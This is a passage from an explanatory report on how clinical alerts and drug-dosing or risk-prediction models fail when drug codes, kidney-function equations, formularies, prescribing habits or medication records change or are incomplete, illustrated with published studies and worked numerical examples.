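Models can also fail on drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, if patients had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, an alert reminded doctors to order one. Amiodarone commonly makes the thyroid underactive. In November 2009, the drug's internal code in the hospital's outpatient record system changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for code 40.

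*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert for patients on amiodarone that began to fail after the drug's code changed. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them, but it could not fire for anyone who started after the change. Because the alert applies only after a year of treatment, the change had no visible effect in the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. If a fifth of patients stop the drug each year and the same number start it, such an alert misses 20% of eligible patients two years after the change and 36% after three years.

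Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients while he was demonstrating the record system. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The researchers estimated from the alert's usual trend that it should have fired 33,293 times during the malfunction. It fired 23,519 times, which is 9,774 (29%) fewer. The alert can fire repeatedly for one person, so fewer than 9,774 patients were affected. The study did not measure harm.

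Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction of this general kind, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a contributing factor. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, but only six officers had found any by reviewing alert performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents volunteered from a professional mailing list, so these figures don't give a national rate.

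The code for amiodarone had changed, but the treatment had not. Predictions can also go wrong when a hospital changes which drugs it stocks, or when doctors start giving a drug to different kinds of patients.

### Codes and units that change while care stays the same

A lost code can cause missed alerts or false ones, depending on how the rule uses it. The thyroid alert required amiodarone on the medication list, so it stopped firing when the code no longer matched. Another alert at the same hospital recommended antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. It depended on an external service that sorts drugs into classes. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return an empty antiplatelet class. Every patient with the disease then appeared untreated, and the alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the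 expected 24,751. Users began reporting this fault almost immediately, but nobody noticed the missing thyroid alerts for more than three years.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that updates to code sets were a recurring cause of alert malfunctions across organizations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases involving the code for how a patient takes a drug, some of which led to false alerts and others to missed ones. A common cause was a list of codes that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream, as with many skin creams.

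The same fault can change a dose. The IWPC warfarin formula subtracts 0.5503 from its total, before squaring it, for a patient who takes amiodarone. If the 60-year-old woman in the earlier example took it, her dose would be 5.6692² = 32.1 mg a week. A calculator that fills in the formula from the record but still checks for amiodarone's old code would leave out that term and return 38.7 mg, 20% too high.

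A laboratory result can change in meaning while keeping the same name and unit. According to the National Kidney Foundation (2026), laboratories had standardized most creatinine tests by 2011, which lowered the average result by 12%. Suppose a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg had a creatinine of 1.25 mg/dL on the old test. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a creatinine clearance of 56 mL/min. On the new test, the same blood sample would read 1.10 mg/dL, and the formula would give 64 mL/min. If a drug's label calls for half the dose below 60 mL/min, he would have received half the dose before the change and the full dose after it, although his kidney function was the same. Many labels still have cutoffs from studies that used the old tests.

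### The 2021 kidney-function equation

Laboratories usually report kidney function as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume that the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². The most widely used equations come from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). Its 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In 2021, the group refitted the equation without race. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the two versions are:

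2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

The new equation lowers the estimate for Black patients and raises it for everyone else. The table gives the results for 65-year-old men.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009, Black | 2009, not Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| 1.7 | 47.7 | 41.1 | 44.2 |

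Doctors adjust some drugs when eGFR falls below 45. Under the new equation, a Black man with a creatinine of 1.7 moves below that threshold, while a non-Black man with a creatinine of 1.6 moves above it.

*National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2022) applied the old and new equations to 44,360 participants in a national health survey to estimate how many Americans would cross a dosing threshold. Nationwide, switching to the new equation would lower recommended doses for 222,000 Black adults (95% confidence interval 169,000 to 275,000) and reverse dose reductions for 1.47 million other adults (1.22 to 1.73 million). The affected drugs include treatments for diabetes, seizures and bacterial infections, according to Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing*. These figures are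 projected from guidelines and do not count actual changes in prescriptions.

*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found that, in the US military's health system, the new race-free equation increased the number of Black adults with an eGFR of 30 to 44 by 37.8% and reduced the number of other adults in that range by 28.1%.

The effect can be much smaller at a single clinic. Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, studied 300 Black patients at a diabetes center in Washington, D.C. Removing the coefficient raised the share whose estimated kidney function ruled out metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, from 8.02% to 8.36%, a difference of one patient. The average eGFR fell from 81.8 to 75.0, but most patients were too far above the cutoff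 to fall below it.

The effect of adopting a new kidney-function equation also depends on which equation it replaces. Butrovich, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 2021 CKD-EPI equation on anticancer pharmacotherapy*, simulated dosing for 3,931 cancer patients. Switching from the 2009 equation to the 2021 version raised Black patients' odds of being ruled out for the chemotherapy drug cisplatin because of kidney function by 48%, and lowered other patients' odds by 27%. When the 2021 version was compared with Cockcroft-Gault, which has no race term, the change was similar in both groups.

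When a new equation moves a patient's estimated kidney function across a dosing threshold, the new dose isn't necessarily better. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues report that the 2009 equation overestimates kidney function in Black patients by 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m², while the 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6. For other patients, the 2021 equation is too high by a median of 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the underestimate in Black patients to 0.1.

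Laboratories switched equations at different times, which creates a further problem for models trained on hospital records. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues against the change, reports that the large US laboratory companies LabCorp and Quest switched in February and July 2022. About two thirds of clinical laboratories had switched by July 2026, according to HCPLive's *The Shift to the 2021 CKD-EPI Equation for Medication Decision-Making* (2026). Records from these years therefore contain eGFR values from both equations, and a model can't tell them apart unless each result is labelled with its equation.

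Dosing tools are now changing too. In June 2026, five US pharmacy organizations endorsed replacing Cockcroft-Gault with the 2021 equation for decisions about medicines in adults, after converting the result to the patient's own body size:

eGFR in mL/min = reported eGFR × body surface area / 1.73

The National Kidney Foundation's *Best Practices for Integrating within EHR Systems* advises software companies to show only the converted eGFR on dosing screens and to label it with the equation and unit. Using the wrong figure can change the dose. In Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues' patients, Cockcroft-Gault clearance averaged 93 mL/min using actual body weight, while the 2021 eGFR averaged 75 before conversion and 86 after. The Spanish vancomycin model described earlier raises creatinine clearance to the power 0.75. Entering 75 instead of 93 would lower its predicted drug clearance, and so the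 dose, by 15%. Entering 86 would lower it by about 6%.

### When the formulary changes

When a hospital replaces one drug with another, the effect on a model depends on how the model represents drugs. If each drug has its own input, the substitute has none, and the model cannot distinguish patients who take it from patients who take nothing. If the inputs are drug classes, the model assumes the substitute has the average effect of the drugs in that class in the training data.

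The antibiotics azithromycin and clarithromycin show how a class average can mislead. Both are macrolides, but clarithromycin strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin, while azithromycin barely affects it. Suppose clarithromycin raises simvastatin exposure tenfold, azithromycin has no effect, and 95% of the macrolide courses in the training data were azithromycin. The average exposure with a macrolide is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times normal. If a shortage forces the hospital to switch to clarithromycin, the resulting concept shift leaves the model predicting a 45% increase when exposure actually rises tenfold.

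A model that represents each drug by its enzymes and targets could in principle detect the difference, but such models also lose much of their accuracy on drugs that were not in their training data.

After a switch from one drug to another, the few patients who stay on the old drug may be those who couldn't tolerate the new one or whose doctors considered a change too risky. They can differ from the patients who took the old drug when it was standard.

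### When doctors give a drug to different patients

A drug can stop being a sign of severe illness even if the formulary stays the same. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) use vasopressors as an example in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They expect the drugs' effect on blood pressure to be stable across hospitals. But vasopressors are also associated with death because severely ill patients receive them, and this association can shift with treatment policy.

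In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, of whom 200 are severely ill. The risk of death is 40% for the severely ill and 5% for the rest, and a certain drug doesn't change either risk. At first, doctors give the drug to 160 of the severely ill patients and 40 of the others. Later the drug becomes routine, and they give it to 180 of the severely ill and 480 of the others.

| Period and treatment | Died | Survived | Risk of death |
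|---|---|---|---|
| Before, took the drug | 66 | 134 | 33.0% |
| Before, did not take it | 54 | 746 | 6.8% |
| After, took the drug | 96 | 564 | 14.5% |
| After, did not take it | 24 | 316 | 7.1% |

Before the change, patients on the drug were about five times as likely to die as other patients. Afterwards they were only about twice as likely. Patients were equally sick in both periods, and 120 died in each. A model trained on the first period, with the drug as its only input, would predict 241 deaths in the second, about twice the true number. Its AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.58.

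The model errs because it uses the drug as a proxy for severity, which the record leaves out. If the record included severity, a model could learn that the drug makes no difference once severity is known. The change in prescribing would then be only a covariate shift, and the predictions would stay correct.

Londschien and colleagues trained models to rely less on such unstable links, using data on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases. Their method, anchor regression, minimizes

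sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × Σ n × (average error)²

The second sum runs over groups of patients, such as hospitals, and n is the number of patients in each. A larger γ penalizes a model more for predicting too high on average in one group and too low in another. The two periods in the table can serve as groups. The death rate is 12% in both, but the share of patients on the drug rises from 20% to 66%, so any positive weight on the drug would raise the average prediction in the second period. A large γ therefore pushes that weight toward zero. Londschien and colleagues found that the method improved predictions in new databases, especially those least like the training data. The drawback is that the model loses a signal that was useful while prescribing stayed the same.

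### Models that imitate past prescriptions

Some models recommend drugs by learning what doctors prescribed to similar patients. This helps when doctors' choices reflect facts that the record leaves out, but the model learns old habits along with good judgment.

Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, describe one such model, EviDrug. From a patient's diagnoses, procedures and earlier prescriptions, it first calculates a probability π for each drug class on a fixed list. It then retrieves similar past cases and calculates ȳ, the weighted share of them that received the drug. The combined probability is

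p = (π + s × ȳ) / (1 + s)

where s is a learned number between 0 and 4 that sets how much the past cases count. Suppose π is 20% and s is 3. If 60% of the similar cases received the drug, p rises to 50%. If none did, p falls to 5%, which is what happens to a drug that the hospital had not yet stocked when those cases occurred. Later steps can raise the score again, but only within fixed limits. EviDrug can't recommend a drug at all if its class is missing from the list. If the class is on the list, the model can recommend the class but can't judge whether the new drug suits the patient better than the old one.

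Rarely used drugs have a different problem. EviDrug also uses counts of how often each drug accompanies each diagnosis. It estimates the share of a drug's visits that include the diagnosis as

(visits with both + b) / (visits with the drug + 2b)

where b is a small constant that prevents zeros, and compares this with the share among visits without the drug. Take b as 1 and a diagnosis that appears in 5% of visits. If doctors prescribed a drug three times, never for this diagnosis, the formula gives 1/5, or 20%. The drug then appears to have a positive link with a diagnosis it has never accompanied. For a drug with 2,000 visits and no such diagnosis, the formula gives 0.05%, a strong negative link. The rest of the network may learn to discount the first result, but three visits give it little to learn from.

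Training also penalizes EviDrug for recommending combinations with listed interactions. The penalty lowers a drug's score if the drug interacts with more of the recommended combination than average, and raises it if the drug interacts with less. A little-studied drug has few listed interactions, so the penalty can raise its score for lack of evidence.

Li and colleagues tested EviDrug on three hospital databases, where its average precision was 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. Average precision here measures agreement with what doctors prescribed, not whether patients did well. Training also penalizes the model whenever it ranks a drug the doctor did not prescribe above one the doctor did, even if the unprescribed drug would have been better. One of the databases, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022, so it combines prescribing habits from a 14-year period.

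Even with retraining, a model can take a long time to reflect a new formulary. Suppose a hospital has five years of records in which 60% of pneumonia patients received drug A, and then replaces it with drug B. Three months later, A appears in 57% of the pneumonia records and B in 3%. If the model gives every record equal weight, B will take five years to become as common as A in the records. If doctors follow the model's advice during that time, their prescriptions also add to the evidence for A.

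### Accuracy measured year by year

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the performance of models that use medication records changes over time. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at the Mass General Brigham hospital group, using 103 features drawn from diagnoses, medicines, procedures and laboratory tests. The data covered the US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015 and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

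One study trained models on records up to different years and tested them all on patients from 2020. A standard regression model trained on all records through 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888. The same type of model trained only on records through 2015 scored 0.824, so its advantage over random ranking was about a sixth smaller. On average across test years, models of this type lost 5% of that advantage after two years and 12% after eight. Models trained on a single year of data lost more than 17% after eight years.

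The coding switch probably explains only part of this loss. Moving the last training year back from 2016 to 2015 lowered AUROC by only 0.006 and 0.017 for two other methods. Xiong and colleagues grouped the diagnosis codes into broader categories that work across both systems, which may have reduced the effect of the switch. The standard model trained through 2015 also had four fewer years of data, as well as older data, and the pandemic may have changed who was at risk. The researchers identified suicide attempts from diagnosis codes, so the switch could have changed the recorded outcome as well as the inputs.

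Only some of the features were medicines, and most of the ten most influential were diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder and alcoholism. The study does not isolate the effect of a formulary change, so it can't show how much error such a change causes by itself. A hospital knows when it switched drugs, so it could estimate this from its own records. It would compare the model's errors before and after the switch in patients who would normally receive the replaced drug, then subtract any change in errors over the same months in patients whose drugs stayed the same.

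## What missing records do to alerts and doses

A model can fail when the patient's record lacks data the model needs, even if the drug codes are correct and prescribing is stable. An interaction alert can't fire for a drug that isn't on the medication list, and a dosing calculator can't estimate kidney function without a creatinine result.

### What is missing and why

| Gap or error | Common reason | Likely effect |
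|---|---|---|
| Drug prescribed elsewhere | The other provider's system doesn't send it | Missed interaction |
| Over-the-counter drug | The patient buys it without a prescription | Missed interaction |
| Listed drug that the patient no longer takes | Nobody removed it | False alert |
| Weight | Nobody weighed the patient, as in an online visit | Wrong dose |
| Recent creatinine | No doctor ordered the test | Wrong dose |
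| Allergy | Another hospital holds it, or a nurse typed it as free text | Missed allergy warning |
| Genotype | No test, or a test for too few variants | Wrong starting dose |

In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, a Finnish study, doctors said their medication lists were rarely up to date because drugs prescribed at other units didn't appear automatically. Stopping a drug in their own system also didn't update the national prescription database. A pharmacy's fill record has no creatinine results, which matters in Utah's debate over which records an AI renewal service needs.

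*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covers 328 dialysis patients, of whom 80 lacked at least one of 16 laboratory results. Which results were missing depended strongly on the treatment center, so the gaps came more from testing routines than from lost data. Some tests are almost never in the record. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a directly measured creatinine clearance was missing for more than 99% of 707 patients at a North Carolina hospital. Most dosing tools need only a recent serum creatinine result.

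### How much care happens outside one system

Researchers measure this gap by comparing a provider's EHR with insurance claims, which cover visits to any provider that bills the insurer. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) did this for more than 110,000 Medicare patients aged 65 and over in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness*. They averaged the shares of a patient's hospital stays and outpatient visits that the EHR captured, and called this average "EHR continuity". It was 27% in a Massachusetts system and 26% in one in North Carolina.

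The EHR captured medicines less completely than diagnoses. Even among the 10% of North Carolina patients with the highest predicted continuity, it captured an average of 54% of the medication facts checked, compared with 75% of the diagnoses. In Massachusetts, it captured 84% of the medication facts and 85% of the diagnoses. Lin and colleagues had earlier found up to 17 times as much misclassification in patients with under 10% of their visits on record as in those with at least 80%.

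*Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps more recently, among about 12,900 older patients a year with type 2 diabetes at a Florida health system. The system's electronic records held 38% of the visits in Medicare claims. Depending on the class of diabetes drug, they listed the drug for 54% to 63% of the patients who had filled a prescription for it. They included a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease for only 43% of the patients whose claims showed one, so a dosing rule that relies on the recorded diagnosis would miss more than half of them.

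Researchers disagree about what share of a patient's visits a record must capture to be usable in studies that compare groups of patients. Lin and colleagues put the minimum at 60%, while Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, found 30% sufficient among Medicaid patients in Florida. Those patients averaged 20%, and the average would have been lower if the study had included patients with no captured visits. Group comparisons can tolerate some errors, and neither threshold shows that one patient's medication list is complete enough for an interaction check.

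### How accurate medication lists are

Medication lists can be wrong even when one doctor and one pharmacy provide most of the care. Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, studied 751 older Dutch patients using data from 2010 to 2012. A nurse visited each patient at home and wrote down what they took, and the researchers compared this with the doctor's and pharmacist's lists. The three lists disagreed for 72% of patients and 22% of medicines. Disagreement was more common for painkillers (44%) than for heart and blood-pressure drugs (15%).

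A third of these discrepancies were differences in dose. The rest imply that the doctors' lists lacked about 12% of the prescribed medicines and the pharmacists' lists about 10%. If the two sets of gaps were unrelated, only about 1% of medicines would be missing from both lists. The actual figure was about 7%, so merging the lists would have helped much less than expected.

Sixty-one percent of the patients also took at least one over-the-counter medicine. Few of these medicines were dangerous, but nine patients took an anti-inflammatory painkiller by mouth, and one took miconazole, an antifungal that slows the breakdown of warfarin.

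Estimates of how complete medication lists are vary with the type of list and whether researchers count over-the-counter drugs. *Using personal health records for medication continuity during transition of care* cites a Dutch study in which the national dispensing record held 67% of patients' medicines, and another in which records that patients had been asked to update held 82%. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, doctors admitting 65 patients recorded 189 medicines, while pharmacists found 334, so the doctors' total was 57% of the pharmacists'. In a larger study it cites, doctors recorded 2,548 medicines and pharmacists found 3,085, which puts the doctors' total at 83%.

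Lists also contain drugs that patients no longer take. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* found that 10.3% of the entries for 327 patients were out of date and 9.3% were duplicates. It also found that 32.4% of the patients had at least one prescription missing. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* found that the electronic prescription record matched what the patient took in only 35.5% of cases.

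### How many interactions an alert misses

If each drug a patient takes has an 80% chance of being on record, and the database lists every interaction, the software will miss 20% of the interactions between a newly ordered drug and the patient's other drugs. The doctor's order identifies the new drug, so the software misses an interaction only when the other drug is not on record.

A later review of the stored list can catch an interaction only if both drugs are on the list. If each drug has an 80% chance of being listed, independently of the others, the chance that both are listed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the review misses 36% of interactions. For a patient on ten drugs, the review would check about 29 of the 45 pairs on average, and the chance that all ten drugs are listed is 11%.

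Gaps are often not independent. If both drugs come from the same outside pharmacy, and its data arrive either completely or not at all, then the two drugs are present or absent together. The review then misses 20% of their interactions instead of 36%. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the two gaps,

share missed = 0.36 − 0.16ρ

| Chance that a drug is on record | Missed at ordering | Missed in review, independent gaps | Missed in review, same pharmacy |
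|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 55% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The average risk is lower when both drugs come from the same pharmacy, but it is concentrated in the 20% of patients whose pharmacy sends no records. For them, the review misses every interaction between drugs from that pharmacy.

Outdated entries cause the opposite error, alerts about drugs the patient has stopped. If 10.3% of entries are out of date, as in Sweden, and these drugs interact as often as the others, about one in ten alerts at ordering will be of this kind. In a review of the stored list, about one in five alerts will be.

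Sragow, Bidell and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions*, counted real alerts that depended on linking a patient's records. They used three years of data on 49.7 million patients from a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that processes prescription claims for insurers. The company produced 242,646 alerts for serious interactions. Of these, 2,388 (1.0%) involved drugs the patient had obtained under two different insurance identities, so the company would have missed them without linking the two. The share rose to 1.9% in January, when many Americans change plans, and to 3.0% at age 65, when most become eligible for Medicare.

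The 1% covers only one kind of gap within one company and leaves out drugs that patients bought with cash or through another benefit manager. Sragow and colleagues estimate that up to 10% of serious interaction alerts in the United States are missed because records aren't shared. That may be too high, since the method they describe, scaling the 1% up to the whole insured population, gives about 6%. Three of the four researchers worked for Express Scripts, a benefit manager.

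A missed alert doesn't always change what the patient receives. Pharmacies overrode 73.5% of the alerts in this study and dispensed the drug anyway. If the missed alerts were similar, about a quarter would have led to a different prescription or none.

### How a missing creatinine changes the dose

Suppose a patient's true creatinine clearance is 40 mL/min, but the record has no recent creatinine and the software fills in 80. If the kidneys remove all of the drug, its clearance is proportional to creatinine clearance. The software therefore assumes twice the true clearance and recommends twice the right dose:

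exposure = (2 × correct dose) / true clearance = 2 × target exposure

With a target of 480 mg·h/L, the patient's exposure would be 960. The error is smaller if the liver also removes some of the drug. If the kidneys account for half of the drug's clearance at 80 mL/min, exposure rises by a third. In the Spanish vancomycin model described earlier, the drug's clearance is proportional to creatinine clearance to the power 0.75, so exposure would be 1.68 times the target, or about 807, which is still well above the usual limit of 600.

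Replacing missing creatinine clearances with the average gives the wrong exposure even on average. Suppose half the patients on a ward have a clearance of 40 and half have 120, and all of them get a dose that would produce an exposure of 480 at the average clearance of 80. Exposure is dose divided by clearance, so the first group's exposure would be 960 and the second group's 320, for an average of 640. The average is too high because overestimating a low clearance raises exposure by more than underestimating a high one lowers it.

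A missing weight has a similar effect. The Cockcroft-Gault formula multiplies by weight, so software that fills in 80 kg for a 60 kg patient overestimates creatinine clearance by a third. A measured drug level would reveal part of either error, but only after the first doses.

### Filling in the gap

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, such as an average, the patient's last known result, or a prediction from age, sex and diagnoses. Using the last creatinine result assumes that kidney function has not changed since. Multiple imputation generates several plausible values instead of one. In the ward example, imputed values of 40 and 120 would produce doses that differ threefold, so the doctor would know to order a creatinine test before choosing a dose.

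Standard multiple imputation assumes that data are missing at random given the rest of the record, which is often doubtful. Fülöp and colleagues point out that a missing INR in a warfarin patient often means that the patient is ill or has stopped taking the drug. Half of the 14 warfarin studies they reviewed did not report how they handled missing data. They recommend that a dosing algorithm report less confidence when more data are missing, and give no dose recommendation when too much critical information is missing.

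Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, explain why imputation can work well for prediction even when data are missing not at random. If developers fill the gaps by a fixed rule and train a sufficiently flexible model on the result, the model can learn what the filled values tend to mean. With enough data, almost any rule leads to the best possible predictions. Training a separate model for each pattern of missing fields also leads to the best possible predictions with enough data, but ten fields can produce 1,024 patterns, most with few patients.

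These results don't apply to a pharmacokinetic formula, which treats a filled-in value of 80 as if it had been measured. They also depend on values being missing for the same reasons when a model is used as when it was developed. Developers need a rule for filling in missing values one patient at a time, which standard multiple imputation generally doesn't provide.

### Treating absence as information

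A missing-value indicator is an extra input that is 1 if a value is absent and 0 if it is present. It lets a model use the fact that a value is missing. Catoire and colleagues give the example of an emergency department that predicts brain injury partly from whether patients take a blood thinner. Patients with a brain injury are less able to report their medicines, so an unknown answer raises the probability of injury. An answer of "no" lowers it, both because the patient does not take a blood thinner and because the patient was able to answer.

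The indicator works only if the link between a missing value and the outcome stays the same. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have poor kidney function, and each hospital tests 400 patients. Doctors at Hospital A test mainly patients they suspect of having kidney disease, so they find 180 of the 200. Hospital B tests whoever comes on a day when the laboratory is open.

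| Hospital | Patients without a test | Of these, with poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 20 (3.3%) |
| B | 600 | 120 (20%) |

A model trained at Hospital A learns that patients without a creatinine result almost certainly have healthy kidneys, so it recommends a full dose for them. At Hospital B, that assumption would be wrong for one in five untested patients. Creatinine results are missing for 60% of patients at both hospitals, so comparing the rates of missing results would not reveal the problem.

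Such differences occur in real hospitals. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* describes a model that predicts kidney damage caused by the dye used in heart imaging. One of its inputs is HbA1c, a blood test for long-term blood sugar control.

| Hospital site in China | HbA1c missing | Kidney damage, tested patients | Kidney damage, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
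| Dali | 44.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Baoshan | 82.6% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

Untested patients had a lower risk than tested patients at both sites. But a model that had learned the 10.0% risk of Dali's untested patients would have underestimated the risk of Baoshan's by about a third. Test-ordering habits explain only part of this difference, since Baoshan's tested patients also had a higher risk than Dali's.

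Testing habits can also change over time at one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, found missing-data indicators useful but warned that new clinical policies can change what a missing test means. Introducing the model can have the same effect if doctors start ordering tests to supply its inputs. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) proposes modeling the pattern of visits and tests together with the outcome. On data from an intensive-care database, this improved predictions of death when the pattern changed.

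### Training on many patterns of missing data

Developers can also hide different parts of the training records at random, so that the model learns to predict from whatever remains. The model then needs no imputation in use, but its training must include patterns of missing data like those in use. The method also assumes that the absence of a value adds no information about the outcome beyond what the remaining inputs provide. When doctors skip a test for a reason, the model can't learn this from randomly hidden values.

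Training with varying amounts of hidden data produced modest gains in a severe test. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a model that predicts cancer survival from genetic data. In one group of lung cancer patients, 175 of the 197 genetic inputs were absent, and no training method can recover information that the remaining 22 don't contain. The training raised the average score from 0.510 to 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking. When the researchers combined several trained models, one of the two combinations showed no gain.

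### Why the best model depends on the missingness rate

In the cases above, entries were often missing for a medical reason. Zhou and colleagues prove that a model can need changing even if entries go missing purely at random, as long as the record doesn't mark them as missing. At one regional healthcare provider, records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for the virus. According to public health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had received the vaccine at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though the patients hadn't changed.

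An invented drug example shows what such a jump does to predictions. Suppose 40% of patients take an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The risk of bleeding is 8% for them and 2% for everyone else. If the record misses a share m of the users, the risk among patients with no painkiller on their list is

(0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × m × 8%) / (0.6 + 0.4 × m)

| Share of users that the record misses | Patients with the painkiller listed | Bleeding risk if it is not listed |
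|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 32% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 4% | 4.3% |

The last column gives the best possible prediction for each row, although the drug is equally dangerous in all of them. A model trained on records that miss 90% of painkiller users would predict 4.3% for a patient with no painkiller listed. If the hospital then began to record every painkiller, the true figure for such patients would fall to 2.0%, so the better records would make the model's predictions less accurate.

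The weights on other inputs must change too. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, the outcome depends on two inputs, with weights b and c, and the second input equals a times the first plus random noise. When the first input disappears from the record, the best weight on the second changes from c to

c + ab / (a² + 1)

because the second input now also stands in for the first. If a and c are 1 and b is 2, its weight should double.

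Zhou and colleagues' remedy starts by comparing how often each entry appears at the two hospitals. If warfarin is on 8% of the lists at the first hospital and 6% at the second, the second appears to miss a quarter of the entries that the first would record. Engineers can then delete a quarter of the warfarin entries in the training data at random and retrain the model. This assumes that the same share of patients takes warfarin at both hospitals. If the second hospital's rate is lower only because fewer of its patients take warfarin, the engineers will correct for a recording gap that doesn't exist.

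Adjusting for missing data worked on simulated gaps but failed on real ones. Zhou and colleagues trained models on data from one hospital to predict death within 48 hours, then tested them at another. The unadjusted model had an AUROC of 0.593, the two adjusted versions scored 0.540 and 0.555, and a model trained at the test hospital scored 0.713. Adjustment also lowered AUROC when the hospitals' roles were swapped. The researchers note that the hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, and that doctors may have skipped tests for medical reasons.

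### What happens when researchers remove data

Models that estimate a general risk can often tolerate missing inputs, because other inputs provide similar information. *Query, Don't Train* (2025) tested a language model that makes predictions by searching a database for similar patients. Its F1 score was 0.67 with 30% of a patient's features removed and 0.64 with 70% removed. At Baoshan, the kidney-damage model from Dali had an AUROC of 0.819 with HbA1c, 0.821 without it, and 0.832 with only four routine inputs instead of eight. Leaving a test out of a model can be better if most patients at the new hospital have no result for it.

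An interaction alert has no such redundancy. If warfarin is absent from the list, nothing in a standard two-drug rule can take its place.

Losing the history of a treatment can also make a model less accurate. Fülöp and colleagues describe a warfarin model whose accuracy fell from 70.0% to 51.7% when its developers removed the inputs that tracked changes over time. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how missing visits affect the ability to tell the order of diagnoses in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. When they kept only 25% of the visits, both diagnoses were still detectable in 79.4% of the pairs they examined, but the share for which they could tell which came first fell from 76.8% to 12.9%. Order matters for judging side effects, because a drug can't have caused a bleed that happened before the patient took it.

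Data can also be present during training but absent when the model makes a prediction. Hospitals often add a diagnosis late and date it back to an earlier time. In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict a proxy for death using backdated diagnoses, and another using only what the hospital knew at each moment. They tested both on records limited to what was known at the time. The model trained on backdated diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.829 for the other. A dosing model could fail the same way if its training data included medication lists that pharmacists had corrected a day after the first dose.

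### When the outcome is missing too

Missing inputs usually make predictions worse, but missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is, because the hospital never learns about some of the model's errors. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, measured this in 284,011 older patients with cardiovascular conditions. They trained models on one Massachusetts network and tested them on another, scoring each model first with the outcomes in the network's own EHR and then with those in the EHR and insurance claims combined. The "more complete" records are those of the 20% of patients with the highest predicted EHR continuity.

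| Patients' records | Outcome within a year | AUROC, EHR outcomes only | AUROC, EHR and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less complete | Heart attack or stroke | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Less complete | Major bleeding | 0.662 | 0.567 |
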